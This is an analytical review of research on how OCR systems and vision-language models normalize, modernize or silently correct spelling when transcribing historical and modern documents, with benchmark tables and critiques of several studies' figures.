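*Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* compares four ways of doing this. One is statistical machine translation, an older technique that learns from paired texts how groups of letters correspond. Another is a neural network trained from scratch on the same pairs. The remaining two, mT5 and mBART, are language models that had already learned from text in many languages before the researchers trained them further on the pairs. The test texts were Cervantes's plays, *Don Quixote* and a small collection of eighteenth-century Slovene. These are the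 character error rates against the modern-spelling versions, in per cent:

| Text | Left in old spelling | Statistical | Neural, from scratch | mT5 | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervantes's plays | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| *Don Quixote* | 7.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Slovene texts | 21.7 | 2.4 | 26.2 | 48.9 | 9.8 |

The old technique did best overall, since the differences on *Don Quixote* were not statistically significant. When trained on only 3,600 Slovene sentences, two of the other systems moved the text further from the modern version. Both language models date from around 2020, so their scores are weak evidence of how the large models of 2026 would do.

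These programs worked from clean text, so their mistakes did not come from misreading handwriting. In a line from one of the plays, all four correctly changed "moço" to "mozo" ("lad"), but they also altered "Salid fuera" ("come out"), which was already correct. Three of them wrote "Salí fuera", turning a command into "I went out". On a sentence from *Don Quixote*, mT5 and mBART fixed the spelling but dropped the end of the sentence. A normalizing program will sometimes change words that were already correct, and an editor can catch this only by comparing its output with the literal text.

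### Pre-editorial normalization

Clérice and colleagues have worked out the two-step approach in most detail, for medieval manuscripts in Latin and Old French. Recognition models trained to copy the scribe's letters and abbreviations work better on unfamiliar manuscripts than models trained to produce edited text, but few readers or programs can use the literal transcripts. The researchers propose an intermediate stage, pre-editorial normalization, that brings the literal transcript closer to what an editor would print.

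The proposed normalization is limited. The program should separate u from v and i from j, expand abbreviations to fit the grammar and the spelling habits of the text, repair obvious recognition errors and apply modern capitals. It should keep the original punctuation and should not modernize spelling, so a scribe's "f" where classical Latin has "ph" stays. It should also leave abbreviations alone when the context doesn't settle their meaning. In a medical text, "G. dixit" ("G. said") safely expands to "Galenus dixit", after the physician Galen, but the "S." of "S. Parisiensis" in a charter could be Stephanus, Severinus or someone else. If a scribe writes both "molt" and "moult" ("much") in full, nobody can say which one the abbreviation "mlt" stands for.

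To train such a program, the researchers needed many manuscript passages paired with normalized versions, and they built these pairs automatically. A matching program compared machine transcripts of about 33,000 manuscripts with a large collection of published editions. When a page and an edition shared at least five uncommon ten-letter sequences, the program lined up the two texts character by character. Filtering left 4.66 million pairs of short passages. For the test, a philologist corrected or normalized 588 passages from 316 manuscripts by hand.

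The automatic pairs have a serious weakness, because editors had often changed more than the task allows or had followed a different manuscript. The researchers found that among the Latin pairs, 20.5% of words differed between transcript and edition even though the manuscript showed no abbreviation there. In Old French the median was 51%. Recognition errors account for some of these differences, but the model also learned from the pairs, especially in Old French, to make changes that the task definition forbids.

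The researchers trained ByT5, a language model that processes text in units about the size of a letter, which helps it handle odd spellings and symbols. Its character error rate on the test passages was 6.7%, with 6.3% for Latin and 7.6% for Old French. An earlier ByT5 model, trained on six manuscripts of a single Latin work, had a rate of 64.8%. Llama 3 8B, a small general-purpose model from 2024 that worked from written instructions alone, had a rate of 139.9%, which is worse than the 100% an empty output would have scored. On the earlier model's own Latin data, the new model's rate was 11.1%, compared with 130.0% for the earlier model. These are weak baselines, however, and the new model's word error rate of 20.7% means about one word in five still differed from the philologist's version.

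Many of the failures were unwanted normalizations. In Latin, the model tended to write "ph" for the scribe's "f" and "-tio-" for "-cio-", which moved medieval spellings back towards the classical standard. It also expanded "Io." to "Johannis" without evidence for the name. In Old French, it tended to use the forms most common in its training pairs, erasing regional spellings that linguists use to work out where a manuscript came from. It occasionally substituted a different word, such as *iustum* ("just") for *iterum* ("again").

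Even so, the normalized text helped other software somewhat. On the saint's life mentioned earlier, errors on "uie" fell from 66% to 30%. The combined score for dictionary forms, which balances wrong forms against missing ones, rose only from 88.8 to 89.9, and on the hundred most frequent words it fell slightly. This was a harder comparison than the one with Llama because the existing programs already had special training on abbreviated text.

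Normalization remains defensible even when a model over-normalizes despite careful rules, because the literal transcript is kept. A linguist who distrusts a "ph" can check the recognition model's output. Clérice and colleagues also conclude that normalization belongs in a layer separate from transcription.

### Reading and normalizing at once

The alternative is to train one model to go straight from the image to normalized text, as Romero and colleagues did. This saves a step, and someone who only wants to read the document may see no need for a literal version. But when a word is wrong, a reader who has only the normalized text can't tell whether the model misread the letters or read them correctly and guessed the wrong word. Clérice and colleagues cite a case from earlier research in which a model expanded the abbreviation "dia" to *diaconus* ("deacon") where the text meant *diabolus*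 ("devil").

The clearest experiment on this question used birth certificates. Bottaioli, Tarride and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized vs Diplomatic Annotation*, a study first presented in 2024, took 201 handwritten certificates from Tacuarembó in Uruguay and trained the same recognition model twice. One version learned from the civil registry's database, where dates had a fixed format and clerks had often cut parents' middle names to an initial, though not consistently. "Alberto Carlos Bustos" might appear there as "Alberto C. Bustos" or "A. Carlos Bustos". The other version learned from new transcripts that copied the handwriting letter by letter, which took about ten hours to prepare. The researchers tested both versions on the same 20 certificates, each against its own kind of reference. The character error rates, in per cent and ignoring capitals and accents, were:

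| Field | Trained on registry data | Trained on literal transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of registration | 0.00 | 3.31 |
| Jurisdiction | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Day of birth | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Child's full name | 2.25 | 1.73 |
| First parent's name | 10.43 | 2.02 |
| Second parent's name | 15.81 | 5.70 |

The model trained on registry data handled dates perfectly, converting the year "dos mil dieciseis" on one certificate to "2016". But it made serious errors in parents' names. It sometimes shortened a middle name to the wrong initial, and where a parent had no middle name it added one that wasn't there, presumably because the names in its training data usually had something in that position. A false initial in a birth record looks ordinary, and could lead someone searching for a person's parents to the wrong family.

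The experiment is weaker evidence against one-step normalization than it first appears. The perfect scores came from fields with few possible values, since the certificates covered only four different years. The errors in names probably came more from the clerks' inconsistency than from normalization itself. Both sets of training data gave the child's name in full, and the two versions of the model did about equally well on it. Training data from a registry that shortened every middle name by the same rule might have produced a more reliable model. But large archives seldom have records that consistent, and the editions used for the medieval manuscripts were not consistent either.

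Bottaioli and colleagues suggest that future work normalize dates and places but transcribe names literally. That seems right for a database of births. A date can be put in a standard form without changing its meaning, but the only correct spelling of a surname is the one its owner uses.

### Requested, declared and hidden changes

An archive can meet all the needs described at the start of this section without giving up the literal text. The TEI's paired elements already serve both readers and search engines, and a lemmatizer can work on a normalized copy. An archive that has money for only one version can reasonably choose the readable one, as long as it tells users what it changed. Anyone who asks a model for modern spelling can reasonably make the same choice.

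Changes that users don't know about are harder to defend, even on grounds of convenience. When a model changes "Mooss" to "Moose", it helps people searching for "moose" find that page. But reliable searching requires a consistent rule, and models leave many other old spellings alone. The same search therefore still misses pages, and someone who searches for the old spelling "Mooss" now misses this one.

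In October 2025, Humphries gave an unreleased Google model a page from a merchant's daybook, kept in Albany in 1758, and told it to copy the page exactly. One entry recorded a loaf of sugar, the figure "145", a price of 1 shilling and 4 pence, and a total of 19 shillings and 1 penny. The model wrote "14 lb 5 oz" in place of "145". The arithmetic supports that reading, because a total of 229 pence at 16 pence a pound gives 14 5/16 pounds, or 14 pounds and 5 ounces. Humphries was astonished, but could not get the model to appear again for a second try. The change would have been excellent editing in a footnote or in brackets. Because the model left it unmarked, a historian of colonial trade who relied on the transcript would believe that the clerk had written out the weight, and would have no reason to check the sum.

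## How often models correct misspellings in modern documents

Humphries's figure of about eleven modernized words in 10,000 doesn't show how likely a model is to correct a given old spelling, because there is no count of the old spellings on the pages. Researchers who work with modern text can avoid this problem by adding misspellings to ordinary pages themselves, so they know where each one is and can check what the model did with it.

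### Scrambled words on clean pages

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called FaithC4 in this way from 1,455 single pages of web text (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean). They changed about 5% of the characters on each page, mostly in words of four letters or more, and set the result in sharp nine-point type. They made several altered versions of each page. Scrambling shuffled the letters inside a word, turning "standard" into "sdanartd". Random substitution replaced every letter in a word, giving "xkpmewqi", and look-alike substitution swapped some letters for similar ones, giving "stsndord". The Chinese pages had no scrambled version because written Chinese has no spaces between words.

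Fifteen systems transcribed the pages: eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs specialized for OCR, and the traditional recognizers Tesseract and docTR. The general-purpose models received a prompt to return all the text on the page and nothing else. The prompt didn't mention errors, so the results show what these models do by default.

On the unaltered English pages, 13 of the 15 systems had a word error rate below 1.5%. The alterations raised the traditional recognizers' rates by at most 0.72 percentage points. The specialized VLMs' rates rose by 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the system and the kind of alteration, and most general-purpose VLMs' rates rose by 0.6 to 3.4 points. InternVL3.5-4B had the largest rise, 6.9 points on scrambled pages. Among the general-purpose models, only Gemini-3-Flash was as steady as the traditional recognizers, with a rise of at most 0.23 points.

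Lee and colleagues report that traditional recognizers held up best and general-purpose VLMs worst in all three languages, but their figures support this only for English. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B made slightly fewer errors on altered pages than on clean ones, while Tesseract made slightly more. In Korean, random substitution hurt Tesseract more than any other system, and Tesseract already misread 40% of the words on clean pages. Most VLMs also got worse in Korean, often by more than in English. GPT-5.4-mini's error rate rose by an average of 4.2 points in Korean and 1.5 in English.

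### Shares of errors and shares of words

Karamolegkou and colleagues also altered letters in their Greek and Arabic pages, and the median rise in error was 11 to 42 points for the VLMs and 3 to 6 for the traditional recognizers. They point out that the VLMs' larger rise could come from correcting the text or from trouble with unfamiliar strings of letters.

Lee and colleagues sorted the errors on scrambled English words into four groups. An error counted as "rewritten" if the model output the original, unscrambled word. The other groups covered near misses, worse misreadings and unrelated words. The paper describes the results as shares of the altered words. The specialized model olmOCR-2 had the highest rewritten share, at 58.6%.

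That description can't be right, because each row of the table adds up to 100% without a group for correctly copied words. If the percentages were shares of all scrambled words, Tesseract would have misread every one of them, but another table in the same paper puts its error rate on those words at 0.69%. The percentages must be shares of the errors. Lee and colleagues tested a similar set of models on scientific papers and software documentation in an earlier paper, and they define the corresponding figures as a breakdown of the cases where the model failed to copy the altered word.

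To find how many scrambled words a model corrected, the two tables have to be multiplied together. For olmOCR-2:

4.81% of scrambled words wrong × 58.6% of those errors rewritten = 2.8% of scrambled words corrected

The same calculation for nine of the systems gives:

| System | Type | Scrambled words wrong | Share of these errors that restored the original word | Scrambled words corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
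| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialized | 1.15% | 16.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 3.00% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| LightOnOCR-2 | Specialized | 1.96% | 53.7% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 3.95% | 31.3% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2 | Specialized | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% |

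An average English page had about 44 scrambled words, so olmOCR-2 corrected a little over one per page. That is a much smaller problem than readers might infer from the 58.6% figure.

Even the recalculated figures are uncertain. In a separate experiment, the researchers highlighted one word on the page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what it was. The model copied 69.2% of the scrambled words exactly and corrected 4.9%. On whole pages, according to the table above, it got 96% right and corrected 1.2%. Asking about a single word may lead a model to name a word instead of copying letters, but Lee and colleagues don't explain the gap.

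### Errors in words that nobody altered

Most of the extra errors were in the unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on clean English pages and 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong on scrambled pages, about seven times the rate. On an average scrambled page, that is about 16 errors among the 555 unaltered words, compared with fewer than two among the 44 scrambled ones. Qwen3.5-4B's error rate on unaltered words rose about sixfold, while Gemini-3-Flash's rose only from 0.35% to 0.41%.

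This matters to anyone who assumes that a model will make mistakes only where the source is odd. But Lee and colleagues sorted only the errors on altered words, so their results don't show whether the errors on unaltered words were corrections, misreadings or omissions. Every altered page also had dozens of garbled words, and two typos in a business letter may not affect the surrounding words in the same way.

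### Larger models

A natural hope is that bigger models will copy more faithfully. Lee and colleagues tested two families of Qwen models at several sizes, measured in billions of parameters (B), the numbers that training adjusts. The last column here averages the rise in word error rate over the three kinds of alteration:

| Family | Size | Word error rate, clean pages | Average rise on altered pages (points) |
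|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B | 0.39% | 1.63 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B | 0.42% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B | 0.25% | 1.28 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 0.14% | 1.30 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27B | 0.17% | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B | 0.58% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4B | 0.29% | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8B | 0.17% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30B | 0.21% | 1.38 |

Accuracy on clean pages generally improves with size, but sensitivity to altered text doesn't fall steadily. The paper reports that it peaks at 4B and then levels off, which fits Qwen3-VL but not Qwen3.5, where the smallest model had the largest rise. The pattern may be partly noise. On scrambled pages, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate rose by 3.31 points in the main results but by 2.04 in the size comparison. This 1.27-point gap is larger than any difference between the sizes of Qwen3-VL on those pages.

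The earlier paper compared the 4B model with a 235B model. The larger model lost less accuracy when the researchers scrambled words in scientific papers, but 69% of its errors on those words restored the original spelling, compared with 54% for the smaller model. A larger model may thus make fewer errors while a greater proportion of them look like correct text.

### One wrong letter

FaithC4's misspellings are also much worse than the usual typo. On a scrambled page, each altered word has about four altered letters on average, whereas a typo like "Firday" only swaps two. A model might be more likely to correct a word with one wrong letter, because it looks much more like the intended word.

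*HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), the technical report for a small OCR model, introduced CHAOS-Bench in July, a benchmark that measures how often models preserve misspellings in modern documents. It uses page images of academic papers in which one character has been changed in each of two or three words per page, excluding changes that produce another real word. The score is the percentage of altered words that the transcript reproduces with the misspelling intact. HunyuanOCR-1.5 itself did best of six specialized models, keeping 14.2% of the misspellings, while the other five kept between 3% and 6.3%. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) describes another small model released that month, which scored 3.7 points higher than HunyuanOCR-1.5.

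MinerU2.5-Pro copied almost 99% of FaithC4's scrambled words but only 6.3% of the altered words in CHAOS-Bench. The other 94% may not all be corrections, because the CHAOS-Bench score doesn't distinguish corrected words from those the model left out or misread in some other way. But most of them probably were corrections, since the model misreads few ordinary words and is unlikely to have garbled or skipped nearly all of the altered ones.

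Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, provide evidence that models can read a single changed letter in small print. They made 1,000 academic-style pages with three or four one-letter errors each. Qwen3.5-2B kept 7% of the altered words before extra training and 98% after training that rewarded exact copies, so the letters were legible. The gain carried over only partly to CHAOS-Bench, where the model rose from 4% to 51% with the same training, or to 60% with a refined method that also used a second model as a teacher. The refined method raised Qwen3-VL-2B from 2% to 56% on that benchmark. The training pages closely resembled the benchmark's, so these models might improve less on correspondence or forms.

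The same models gave very different results on GlitchText, a set of familiar passages with planted errors on a plain background. Wang and colleagues report correction rates on this set of 15% for Qwen3.5-2B and 8% for Qwen3-VL-2B before training. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026), who introduced GlitchText in *PAR*, found that models rely less on the image as their output gets longer. That may help explain why models copy a full page of academic prose so much less faithfully than a passage on a blank background, although the two tests differ in other ways too.

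Small models correct from about 1% to probably more than 90% of misspellings, depending on the test. Ordinary typing errors are more like those in CHAOS-Bench, with one wrong letter in an otherwise correct page, so FaithC4's low rates are a poor guide to how often models will correct ordinary typing errors.

### Misspelled signs

None of these tests covers the larger commercial models of 2026, for which the best figures come from pictures of signs and labels. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) used an image generator to make 781 scenes in which one word is misspelled and the surroundings suggest the right spelling, such as a sign reading "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. They outlined the word in red and asked 15 models to return only that text. Their rates are shares of all the signs, so they need no recalculation.

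Every model corrected some of the signs, from 8% for the best to 59% for the worst, with an average of 26%. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected 12% and GPT-5.5 corrected 19%. OpenAI and Google have since released models that the test doesn't include. Gemini 3 Flash restored none of the scrambled words in FaithC4 but corrected 11% of the signs, so its FaithC4 result doesn't mean that it always copies text exactly.

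A page of text has no dolphin on it, so the researchers also measured how much of the effect came from the scene. They covered everything outside the red outline in gray, and in another test they cut out the word and enlarged it where necessary. The share of signs that four models corrected fell sharply:

| Model | Whole scene | Surroundings covered | Word cut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
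| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6% | 11.0% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.4% | 24.3% | 7.6% |

In a document, the rest of the sentence gives a similar hint, so it is unclear which figures best apply to a typo in running text. The figures for isolated words are a better match for a name in a form or a label on a drawing. Cheng and colleagues designed the scenes to provoke errors, and they warn that the results do not estimate general accuracy. Blurring the word made the results worse, and GPT-5.5's rate rose to 40%, although some of those answers may be reasonable guesses at letters that were hard to see.

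The signs also give a clearer picture of model size than FaithC4 does. These are the results for the standard versions of Qwen3-VL:

| Size | Copied exactly | Corrected | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 62.2% | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| 32B | 61.0% | 27.5% | 11.5% |
| 235B | 61.2% | 32.4% | 6.4% |

The largest model copied no more signs correctly than the smallest. It produced far fewer garbled readings but more corrections, which is worse for an archive because garbled words are easier to spot than corrected ones. Versions that write out their reasoning before answering corrected even more often at the two smaller sizes, 38% at 8B and 44% at 32B. In one case the reasoning included the printed "uher", followed by doubts about that reading, and ended with "usher".

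### Real misspellings in an archive

The misspellings so far were all artificial, but Gardella and colleagues studied typewritten police and government reports that contain real ones. The 175 pages come from a microfilm archive of more than three million. Because the archive is sensitive, they used only models that could run on their own computers. They instructed the models that accept a prompt to preserve the spelling.

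Qwen 3.6 with its reasoning mode on had the lowest median error rates, with 5.0% of words wrong on the median page. It was also the model that corrected *avejas* and left *permamentes* alone. Surya, a specialized model, corrected fewer misspellings than the other VLMs, but it tended to transcribe unclear Spanish print as English words. The traditional recognizer docTR didn't seem to correct spelling, though it misread some of the misspelled words in other ways.

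The study shows that models with low error rates correct genuine typing errors in real documents, but not how often. Gardella and colleagues give four examples of misspellings and what several systems did with each, but they don't report how many misspellings the pages contain or what share each model corrected. Some apparent corrections may be guesses, since the scans are hard to read. The pages and their reference transcripts are public, so someone could mark every misspelling and count how many each model corrects. This would measure the correction rate on real typewritten pages, which FaithC4 can't do because its errors are artificial.

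Lee and colleagues advise people who need literal transcripts of legal or historical documents to use traditional OCR or carefully chosen specialized VLMs. Traditional OCR works well on their clean English pages, where Tesseract had a word error rate of only 0.31%. On the Uruguayan microfilm, however, the median rate was 29.6% for Tesseract and 25.2% for docTR. An archive that used either tool on the microfilm would keep a few more misspellings but get a quarter or more of all the words wrong. Specialized VLMs are not clearly safer either, because they kept few of the altered words in CHAOS-Bench.

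FaithC4 also tested systems on one set of real documents, 150 PDFs about product compliance, from which they had to extract ten-character product codes. Qwen3-VL-4B, reading the page images directly, scored 35% on a measure that balances missed codes against false ones. When Tesseract transcribed the pages first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes, the score was 86%. Claude is a much more capable model than the 4B Qwen, so the difference is not all due to reading. Qwen3.5-4B, also small, scored 94% directly from the images. Product codes have no standard spelling for a model to restore, so these results concern accurate copying more than normalization.

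Gardella and colleagues suggest combining several systems, since traditional recognizers and VLMs seem to fail in different places. This could be especially useful for catching silent corrections, because Tesseract would be more likely than a second VLM to keep a spelling that the first VLM had corrected. On clean print, a person could check every word where the two systems disagreed. On the microfilm, they would disagree on about one word in four, and checking all of those would take nearly as long as proofreading the page.

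## What models do to historical spelling and shortened words

A typo planted on a modern page has one correct spelling, but eighteenth-century spelling had no such standard. Anyone testing whether a model has modernized an eighteenth-century page must therefore first decide which spellings count as old. This is easier in Russian than in most languages because two governments changed its alphabet by decree, so the dates when letters were abolished are known.

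### Two reforms and a thousand pages

Before Peter the Great, Russian printers used the Church Slavonic script, with about 45 letters and many marks above them. Between 1708 and 1710 Peter introduced the Civil font, a simpler typeface with 38 letters, for secular books. In 1918 the Bolsheviks removed four more letters: ѣ (called yat), і, ѳ and ѵ. They also dropped the hard sign, ъ, from the ends of words, so that "дѣло" ("matter") became "дело" and "столъ" ("table") became "стол". A book from 1770 should therefore contain the letters that the Bolsheviks later removed, but none that Peter had discarded.

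In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Maria Levchenko used this gap between the reforms to test eleven VLMs, including versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Llama. Levchenko's companion paper, *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025), describes the same project but lists twelve models. The models read about 1,030 pages from 428 books of the second half of the eighteenth century, all from a restricted collection of the National Library of Russia. Nobody had transcribed these pages or put them online, so the models had no transcripts to memorize.

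The reference text is diplomatic, meaning it keeps the old spelling, the hyphens and even the printers' mistakes. One expert made it by correcting a machine draft of every page, and a second reader who checked 500 lines agreed with 99.93% of the characters. The basic prompt told the models to preserve the original spelling, so any modernizing went against the instruction.

Levchenko added two measures to the usual error rates. The historical character preservation rate covers letters that belong to the period, namely ѣ, ъ, і and its two-dotted variant ї:

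preservation rate = period letters that the model keeps / period letters in the reference

The archaic insertion rate counts letters in the output that Peter's reform had already removed. The papers report it as an average per document or as the share of files with at least one such letter. A model that modernized every word would get a perfect score of zero on this rate, even though it would also score zero on the previous measure, where zero is very bad.

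### Letters that disappeared

The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 3.36% of all characters wrong but 9.83% of the period letters. Llama 4 Scout, the least accurate, got 42% of the period letters wrong.

The models kept the letter ї least often. Qwen2.5-VL and OpenAI's o4-mini kept it in only 2.1% of cases, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept it in 30.3%. The models mostly wrote і instead. About a fifth of the time, GPT-4.1 wrote the Latin letter i, which looks the same as the Cyrillic і on screen but can cause a Cyrillic search to miss the word.

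Levchenko treats the loss of ї as the clearest case of modernization, arguing that the models recognize the letter and "correct" it to the present-day form. The evidence doesn't establish this. The models wrote і, which the 1918 reform abolished, and a modern edition would have и. Printers were already replacing ї with і during the eighteenth century, so the models moved the spelling forward by a few decades at most. The models may also have misread the letter, since ї and і differ by a single dot and the companion paper lists them as easy to confuse. Levchenko points out that the models replaced ї rather than omitting it, but a misreading could do the same. Neither paper reports how often the models changed і to ї, which would help distinguish misreading from modernization.

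The letter ѣ is a better test because it looks nothing like the modern е, and the models did much better on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept ѣ in 91.7% of cases and the two Claude models in 82% to 86%, though the companion paper gives a somewhat lower range of 77% to 89% across models. OpenAI's models changed ѣ to е most often, but only 2.3% to 6.1% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 93.1% of the hard signs, and the Claude models kept 68% to 73%. The Claude models turned another 17% to 18% into capitals, apparently because eighteenth-century printers often set the letter slightly above the line, so this was a visual mistake rather than modernization. Models from 2025 therefore usually kept the letters that the Bolsheviks abolished, and the very low figures for ї understate how well they kept the others. Still, every word with a final hard consonant ended in a hard sign, so losing even 7% of them would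 leave changes on most pages.

### Letters too old for the book

Some models also made the opposite error, which Levchenko calls over-historicization: they inserted letters that had gone out of use before the books were printed. In this line, the first version is the reference and the second is GPT-4o's:

> двухъ лѣтахъ, десяти мѣсяцахъ, и два-
>
> двухъ лѣтахъ, десѧти мѣсяцахъ, и два-

The text means roughly "two years, ten months and tw-" and breaks off at the end of the line. GPT-4o kept every ѣ and ъ, but in the word for "ten" it replaced я with ѧ, a medieval letter called the little yus. It kept the я in the next word. Levchenko found that ѧ usually appeared where Church Slavonic would have had it, so the substitution is not random and would be correct in a much older text.

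Both errors can occur in the same word. GPT-4.1's transcription of "Ишпанїю" ("Spain") begins "Іспані", which has the с of the modern spelling but also twice uses і, a letter no longer in modern Russian.

GPT-4o inserted archaic letters in 59% of files. Among the models for which Levchenko gives averages, Gemini 2.5 Flash inserted the most, with 1.06 per document, followed by o4-mini with 0.40 and GPT-4.1 with 0.32. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 averaged 0.02, and Claude 3.7 inserted none. These insertions were few compared with the losses. Books from the 1750s to the 1770s had about eight ї per document, and the models would have lost roughly six to eight of them. The companion paper says that the models over-historicized *instead of* modernizing, but its own error counts don't support this.

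Levchenko concludes that the models treat all earlier Russian as a single style labeled "old". The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because it asked for "the original Old Russian orthography" and linguists use "Old Russian" for the medieval language. A model that took the phrase literally had some reason to write ѧ. But the wording can't be the whole explanation if Claude 3.7 inserted no such letters.

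A model can keep most old letters without inserting many wrong ones, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it kept more than nine in ten of both ѣ and ъ while adding almost nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the most ї but also had the highest average for insertions, which fits a trade-off where a model that readily produces old letters keeps more of the right ones and adds more of the wrong ones.

### Small models trained on old print

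To produce the first draft of the reference text, Levchenko had trained TrOCR, the dedicated OCR model, on up to 575 corrected pages from the same collection. On pages kept out of its training, TrOCR had a lower CER than Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.83% against 3.36%) but got more words wrong (7.82% against 4.69%), evidently because its mistakes were scattered over more words. The two models were also tested on different pages, and neither paper reports how many period letters TrOCR kept.

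Levchenko calls the 1.83% an upper bound on what such a model can do, because this one was trained on the same kind of page. The caution is justified, since a Transkribus model for eighteenth-century Russian print, with a reported CER of 2.40% on its own material, had a CER of 26.93% on a sample of these books. An archive that can't correct several hundred pages for training would have done far better with Gemini.

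The Russian comparison sets a trained specialist against untrained general models, so it can't show which kind of model is better suited to the work. Vesalainen and colleagues made a fairer comparison on English print by training both kinds on the same data, about 195,000 images of single lines. The general model, Qwen2.5-VL, then came out ahead:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL | TrOCR |
|---|---|---|
| CER, all lines | 0.60% | 1.05% |
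| CER, color scans | 0.50% | 0.82% |
| CER, black-and-white scans | 0.77% | 1.46% |
| WER, all lines | 2.48% | 3.89% |

Training on faithful transcripts therefore helps a VLM a great deal, but it doesn't stop the modernizing completely, since this model still produced "Ancient" and "employ". How often it did so is unclear. The paper classes three of the examples in its table as spelling changes, and one of those, "phænomena" to "phaenomena", only splits a joined letter.

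TrOCR's other errors tended to stay close to the shapes on the page but could continue through a line, as when "lords of, see Lords" became "jects of, see hards". Qwen's were shorter and harder to notice. It changed "the revolting barons" to "the revolted barons", and "Groans of the Britains" to "Gentleman of the Britains". But TrOCR also made errors that consisted of real words, such as changing "his inequality to fulfil" to "his incapable to fulfil". Both models made many errors that a dictionary check would miss.

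### Other languages and newer models

Levchenko warns that the findings may not carry over to other languages, periods or handwriting. The tendency to modernize does carry over at least to English, where Qwen modernized spelling after special training and Gemini 3 Pro modernized fur traders' spelling. The rates probably don't carry over, because Russian is an extreme case in which publishers have reissued nearly everything from before 1918 in modern spelling.

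There is less evidence of over-historicization in languages other than Russian. It requires an older alphabet with distinctive letters that a model can mistake for general signs of age, as Russian has in Church Slavonic. The nearest English equivalent would be a model adding a medieval þ when transcribing a book from 1750, and Vesalainen and colleagues describe nothing like that.

Medieval Latin is a closer parallel. Where a scribe wrote "f", a printed edition may have the classical "ph". Clérice and colleagues list this swap among the unwanted normalizations that may occur in their automatically matched training pairs. The classical spelling is older than the manuscript but is also the editor's standard, so a model that learned the change would be over-historicizing and normalizing at once. In Russian the accepted standard is the newer spelling, so a single change cannot be both errors.

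The models Levchenko tested all date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. The results show that both errors occur, but are poor evidence of how often models from late 2026 make them. A sample of 100 pages is online with its reference text, so anyone could repeat the test on newer models. However, companies may by now have trained their models on the published reference text, a drawback Levchenko foresaw.

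### Correcting a transcript without the page

Before VLMs could read old pages well, researchers had the same problem with post-correction. Libraries hold millions of pages of faulty text from early OCR systems. Scanning or reading everything again would cost too much, and having a language model correct the text is cheaper. But the model usually has no image of the page, so it can't check whether the printer spelled the word "imploy" or the OCR system misread "employ".

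*Post-correction of Historical Text Transcripts with Large Language Models* (Boros, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2024), the first large test, evaluated fourteen models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on transcripts from eight collections. Most of the models made the text worse. Some prompts asked the models to correct "spelling and grammar", which invites modernization, but a prompt that asked them only to fix OCR mistakes also did more harm than good. The models did the least harm to the worst transcripts, and sometimes improved them, but they made unnecessary changes to nearly perfect ones.

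Later results are better but show the same weakness. In *Bootstrapping AI*, Backer and Hyman (2025) had GPT-4o correct the OCR text of 1,000 letters from the papers of Samuel Gompers, the American labor leader. The average word error rate fell from 35.6% to 20.3%, and the median from 23.9% to 7.6%. They attribute the improvement over the 2024 study to the newer model, but the documents may matter as much, since the earlier collections included Byzantine manuscripts and French radio programs. The Gompers text also had so many errors that there was little correct text for GPT-4o to damage. When GPT-4o read the images directly, its average word error rate was 12.0%.

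Levchenko found that models consistently added errors when they corrected a draft transcription of the Russian books from the text alone. When they also received the page image, they seemed to read the page from scratch and did no better than without the draft.

*ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports on four teams whose systems corrected OCR text from English, French and German newspapers and books without seeing the images. The systems could improve the text significantly, but they repeatedly overcorrected passages that had few errors. The scoring ignored capitals and punctuation, so the true number of needless changes was probably higher than the scores showed.

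An average error rate can hide this, and the organizers therefore added a second score. Each passage counts as +1 if the correction brought it closer to the reference, −1 if it moved it further away and 0 if nothing changed:

score for a passage = sign(error rate before − error rate after)

The scores are then averaged. Suppose a collection has ten passages, one with 10% of characters wrong and nine with 0.4%. A model lowers the first passage's error rate to 1% but raises the others to 0.9% by modernizing a few words in each. The average error rate falls from 1.36% to 0.91%, but the second score is −0.8 because nine of the ten passages got worse. A library with similar holdings would do better to send only its worst pages for correction.

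### Expanding and completing shortened words

Models also lengthen words that the page gives in shortened form. What an editor may do about such words depends on the kind of transcript:

| On the page | In the output | Diplomatic transcript | Semi-diplomatic transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abbreviation: "recd" | received | Forbidden | Allowed under a stated rule |
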